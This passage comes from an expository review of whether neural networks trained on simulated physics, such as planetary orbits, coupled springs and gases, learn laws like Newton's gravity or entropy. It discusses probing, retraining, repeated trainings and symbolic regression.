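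Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted a similar task. Each was given an orbit of 450 points, with the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, even though these models could certainly have stated Newton's law. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and newer models have replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about language models today.

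### Whether retraining erases the law

Retraining changes the network under test and might destroy the law researchers are looking for. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated the experiment with a linear probe on the unchanged transformer, then tested both retraining and probing on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range.

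| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged transformer | 0.91 | 25% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Retraining the whole transformer | 0.05 | 82% |

They traced the damage to the retraining data, in which every star had the same mass. Retraining weakened the numbers inside the network that tracked the planet's speed and distance, but not those that tracked mass. So part of the failure may come from the narrow data rather than from retraining itself.

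The probe's success is modest, however, because an average error of 25% is large for a quantity with an exact formula. Internò and colleagues also chose the layer that scored best on the same 50 test sets they reported, which favours the probe. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 1/r² plus a leftover function of the distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. The result shows that something close to the force can be read from the transformer. That does not guarantee that the transformer uses Newton's variables when it learns a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

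Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted the flow badly, and a probe's estimates of the gas's energy had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true values. Retraining a whole network on the energy raised the correlation to 0.71, because the network learned the energy from the new labels. Vafa and colleagues guard against this by keeping their datasets small and comparing trained networks with untrained ones, at least in the walker and Othello tests.

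### Making the force appear

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the transformer failed to learn the force and changed its training until it did. They first examined the original transformer, published by Vafa and colleagues, which divides coordinates into 7,000 bins and represents each bin with its own list of numbers. These lists start out random, so at first the network has no information about which bins are neighbours. Training taught it the bins' positions only roughly. The best linear prediction of a bin's position from its list had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. With positions this imprecise, the network could not accurately calculate distances or the 1/r² force that depends on them.

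Fewer bins or more data improve the map. In a simpler simulation of oscillating bodies, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. For orbits, they dropped the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then grew from step to step until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then predicted better than the versions with bins.

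The force still did not appear clearly until Liu and colleagues limited how much of the past the network could use. A linear probe for the force reached an R² of about 0.9 when the network could use 100 past positions, and 0.999 when it could use only two. Probes for the lengths of the ellipse's axes and its orientation worked better with the longer memory, reaching an R² of 0.998 with 100 positions and about 0.9 with two. They call the long-memory network Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses, and the short-memory network Newtonian.

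The reason lies in the arithmetic of small time steps:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A coordinate that goes from 1.00 to 1.10 in one time step would reach 1.20 in the next if no force acted on it. If it reaches 1.19 instead, the 0.01 difference is the effect of the force. A network that receives only two positions has to calculate this effect to predict accurately, while one that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

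Liu and colleagues call the limit to two positions a minimal and general assumption, but they chose it because Newton's law relates the next position to the last two. Like SciNet's rule that latent variables advance by a constant, it is a built-in assumption that suits the expected answer. All their simulated stars also had the same mass, so the force per unit of planet mass depended only on the planet's position.

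Liu and colleagues therefore qualify the earlier result by showing that a transformer can represent the force, so the failure came from the setup and not from a general limit of transformers. But they used linear probes and did not retrain their networks on new tasks, so nobody knows whether the Newtonian network would pass the test that the original transformer failed. Their results also support the central point of Vafa and colleagues, since the network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one with two but represented the force less well. They speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

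The studies also use different standards for success. Internò and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.91 (an R² of at most 0.83) as recovery of the law, while Liu and colleagues treat an R² of about 0.9 as only partial recovery.

### Agreement between repeated trainings

A single training run cannot show how much the result depends on the random numbers that training starts from. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained up to 1,000 networks on the same mechanical systems, changing only these numbers.

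Each system has its own small network, which computes a function S of position x and velocity y. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of 172 terms built from the slopes of S. Two standard recipes in physics fit this format. In the Hamiltonian recipe, S is kinetic plus potential energy and the acceleration is −S_x, where S_x is the slope of S in the x direction. In the Lagrangian recipe, S is kinetic minus potential energy and, for simple systems, the acceleration is S_x/S_yy, where S_yy is the rate at which the slope in the y direction changes with y.

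One simple system can't distinguish the Hamiltonian recipe from the Lagrangian one. For a mass on a spring, in suitable units, the Hamiltonian recipe uses S = ½y² + ½x² and the Lagrangian recipe uses S = ½y² − ½x², but both give an acceleration of −x. When Fu and colleagues trained networks on the spring or on a pendulum alone, more than 90% of the networks learned an S of the Hamiltonian type.

They then added systems one at a time: a body falling towards a centre of gravity, a spring whose mass moves at nearly the speed of light, and two invented systems. With more systems, the final layers relied on fewer terms. In one network, the number of important terms for the spring fell from 20 to 6. The share of networks that had been accurate at every stage also fell, although some that had failed on an easy system succeeded after training on harder ones. Most networks switched to an S of the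 Lagrangian type.

For the successful networks, Fu and colleagues measured how well the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian could each be reconstructed from the terms in the final layer. For the fast spring, the R² was nearly the same for the Lagrangian (0.9999) and the Hamiltonian (0.9995). It was higher for the Lagrangian in one of the invented systems (0.98 versus 0.82) and in a double pendulum (0.97 versus 0.73).

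Fu and colleagues answer their title's question with a yes, subject to caveats. Their main measure of agreement is weaker than it looks. They reduced each network's 172 terms to the one combination that varied most, and found that these combinations were strongly correlated across networks. For the simple systems, that combination is mainly the true acceleration, which every accurate network has to output. The switch to the Lagrangian is not very surprising either, as they acknowledge, because they supplied positions and velocities, and the Hamiltonian recipe generally needs momenta instead of velocities. The networks also shared one architecture, and they leave for future work whether networks with different designs would agree.

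In this experiment, more than 90% of the networks converged on the Hamiltonian type while the data were simple, but most moved away from it when the data became more varied. Agreement between repeated trainings therefore shows that the data and the design together favour one answer, but not that the answer will hold for the next system.

### The problem of hindsight

Researchers must already know the law to run any of these tests. A linear probe needs a named quantity to predict. The inductive bias probe needs a postulated state, which Vafa and colleagues list as a limitation. Fu and colleagues compared their networks with two textbook recipes. If a network contained a useful quantity that nobody has named, these methods would miss it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own probes and suggest that a further program could search a network for simple relations without human guidance.

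Shalyt and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which an AI system's theory uses mathematics that people cannot follow. It would then be hard to recognise that the system had discovered anything. They suggest one sign of a discovery might be how far the system compresses the data, which researchers could measure without understanding the theory.

One reply to the problem is that rediscovery is a way to calibrate a method. If a method finds Newton's law in orbits, where the answer is known, researchers can then apply it where the answer is unknown. The dusty-plasma team checked their method on simulated particles in this way before they trusted the unexpected charges. Shalyt and colleagues propose two harder tests, in which researchers either invent worlds with hidden laws or withhold later discoveries from the system. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training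 a system on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

However, an invented world can follow a law that is already known. In one of the worlds in *DiscoverPhysics*, gravity weakens in proportion to the distance instead of its square. In an example answer, a language model gives the right force law and identifies it as the natural form of gravity in two dimensions, a textbook result. The model may have needed the data only to determine which known law applied.

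Calibration is also less convincing if researchers adjust a method until the known answer appears. Liu and colleagues reduced the memory to two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law, but someone studying an unknown system would not know which limit to impose. A fairer calibration would choose all the settings on some known systems and then test the method on other known systems with those settings unchanged.

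The other reply is that formulas and new experiments can settle the matter without knowing the law in advance. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) recommends checking the units of any formula extracted from a network, its behaviour in extreme cases, and its accuracy under conditions absent from the training data. Someone who had never heard of Newton could see that the formulas from the orbit experiment fail such checks. The formula for galaxy 2 never falls below 0.54, so the force would not vanish however far apart the bodies were, or if the planet had no mass. The formula for galaxy 4 adds a distance to the inverse of a mass, which makes sense only if hidden constants convert the units.

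This reply works only if researchers obtain a formula, and Shalyt and colleagues think that AI in physics is moving away from formulas. They contrast BACON, Eureqa and SINDy, which return equations, with recent successes such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. They attribute the change to incentives. Accurate predictions are useful immediately, and general methods with a lot of data and computing power often beat methods built around human theory. A predictor without explicit structure is also harder to refute, because its developers can retrain it after a failure.

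They present this as a shift in emphasis among the most visible systems, not as a rule, and work on formulas continues with AI-Newton and the language models that search for laws. The orbit networks are a small example of the same incentive, since Liu and colleagues would have chosen the Keplerian network if they had judged by prediction alone. Shalyt and colleagues also doubt that every system has a short law to find. In their view, simple laws often exist because processes at different scales can be treated separately. Thermodynamics, which describes a system with a few bulk quantities, is a clear case.

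### What researchers have tested for entropy

No published study appears to have applied the inductive bias probe to a network said to have learned entropy. Kuroyanagi and Yuge checked their gas network against the axioms and compared its output with the known entropy of the gas. They report training one network, and do not report retraining it on new tasks or searching its output for a formula. The other thermodynamic results give reasons to run such tests. Zhang and Xu's neural network predicted their simulated sensors accurately without separating the thermodynamic quantities, and one of Seif and colleagues' classifiers was right every time although its score did not match the dissipated work.

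In the nearest case, Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict the next state of simulated gases in and around stars, then fitted a linear probe for total internal energy. In a two-dimensional simulation of turbulent gas, the best network's probe correlated with the true energy at 0.83, with an average error of 37%. Symbolic regression turned the probe into the formula E = 1.48P, close to the true E = 1.5P.

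The probe result is weak evidence that the network discovered a thermodynamic law. Pressure was one of the network's four inputs, and the researchers calculated the energy labels by multiplying pressure by 1.5. Their control, a linear formula applied directly to the inputs, reached a correlation of only 0.32, but it gave each of about 65,000 input numbers its own weight, whereas the probe used the same weights at every grid point. A control with shared weights would have needed only to learn to multiply pressure by 1.5.

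For a simulated red supergiant star, the formula was E = 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is the density and v the speed towards or away from the star's centre. Internò and colleagues interpret the ρv² term as a correction for the energy of convection. The term has the right units, but internal energy does not include the energy of a gas's overall motion, so it is probably a proxy for something else.

Researchers could run all of these tests on the gas network. For the inductive bias probe, they would label a few clips with arbitrary numbers that depend only on the entropy, retrain a copy of the network, and repeat this many times. If the network relies on entropy, every copy should give the same output for two clips with equal entropy but different energies and volumes. They would have to retrain the early layers too, because the later layers receive only the single number s and would pass automatically.

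Training the network repeatedly from different random starts would help explain why the relation between s and the entropy is a straight line. If every run gave a straight line, the data and design would reliably favour that result. If some runs gave curves, the published line would be partly due to luck.

A further test would use pressure, which Kuroyanagi and Yuge left out of the labels. In thermodynamics, pressure equals the rate at which entropy rises with volume divided by the rate at which it rises with energy. The unknown scale and zero of s cancel in this ratio, so s predicts the force on the piston without any fitting, and the simulation can measure that force directly. With 1,000 discs in the open box at the starting temperature, the van der Waals formula gives a pressure of 0.0119 in the simulation's units, and the ideal-gas formula gives 0.0111. Any increasing function of the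 entropy would give the same ratio, so the test would check how s depends on volume relative to energy, but not whether its scale is right.
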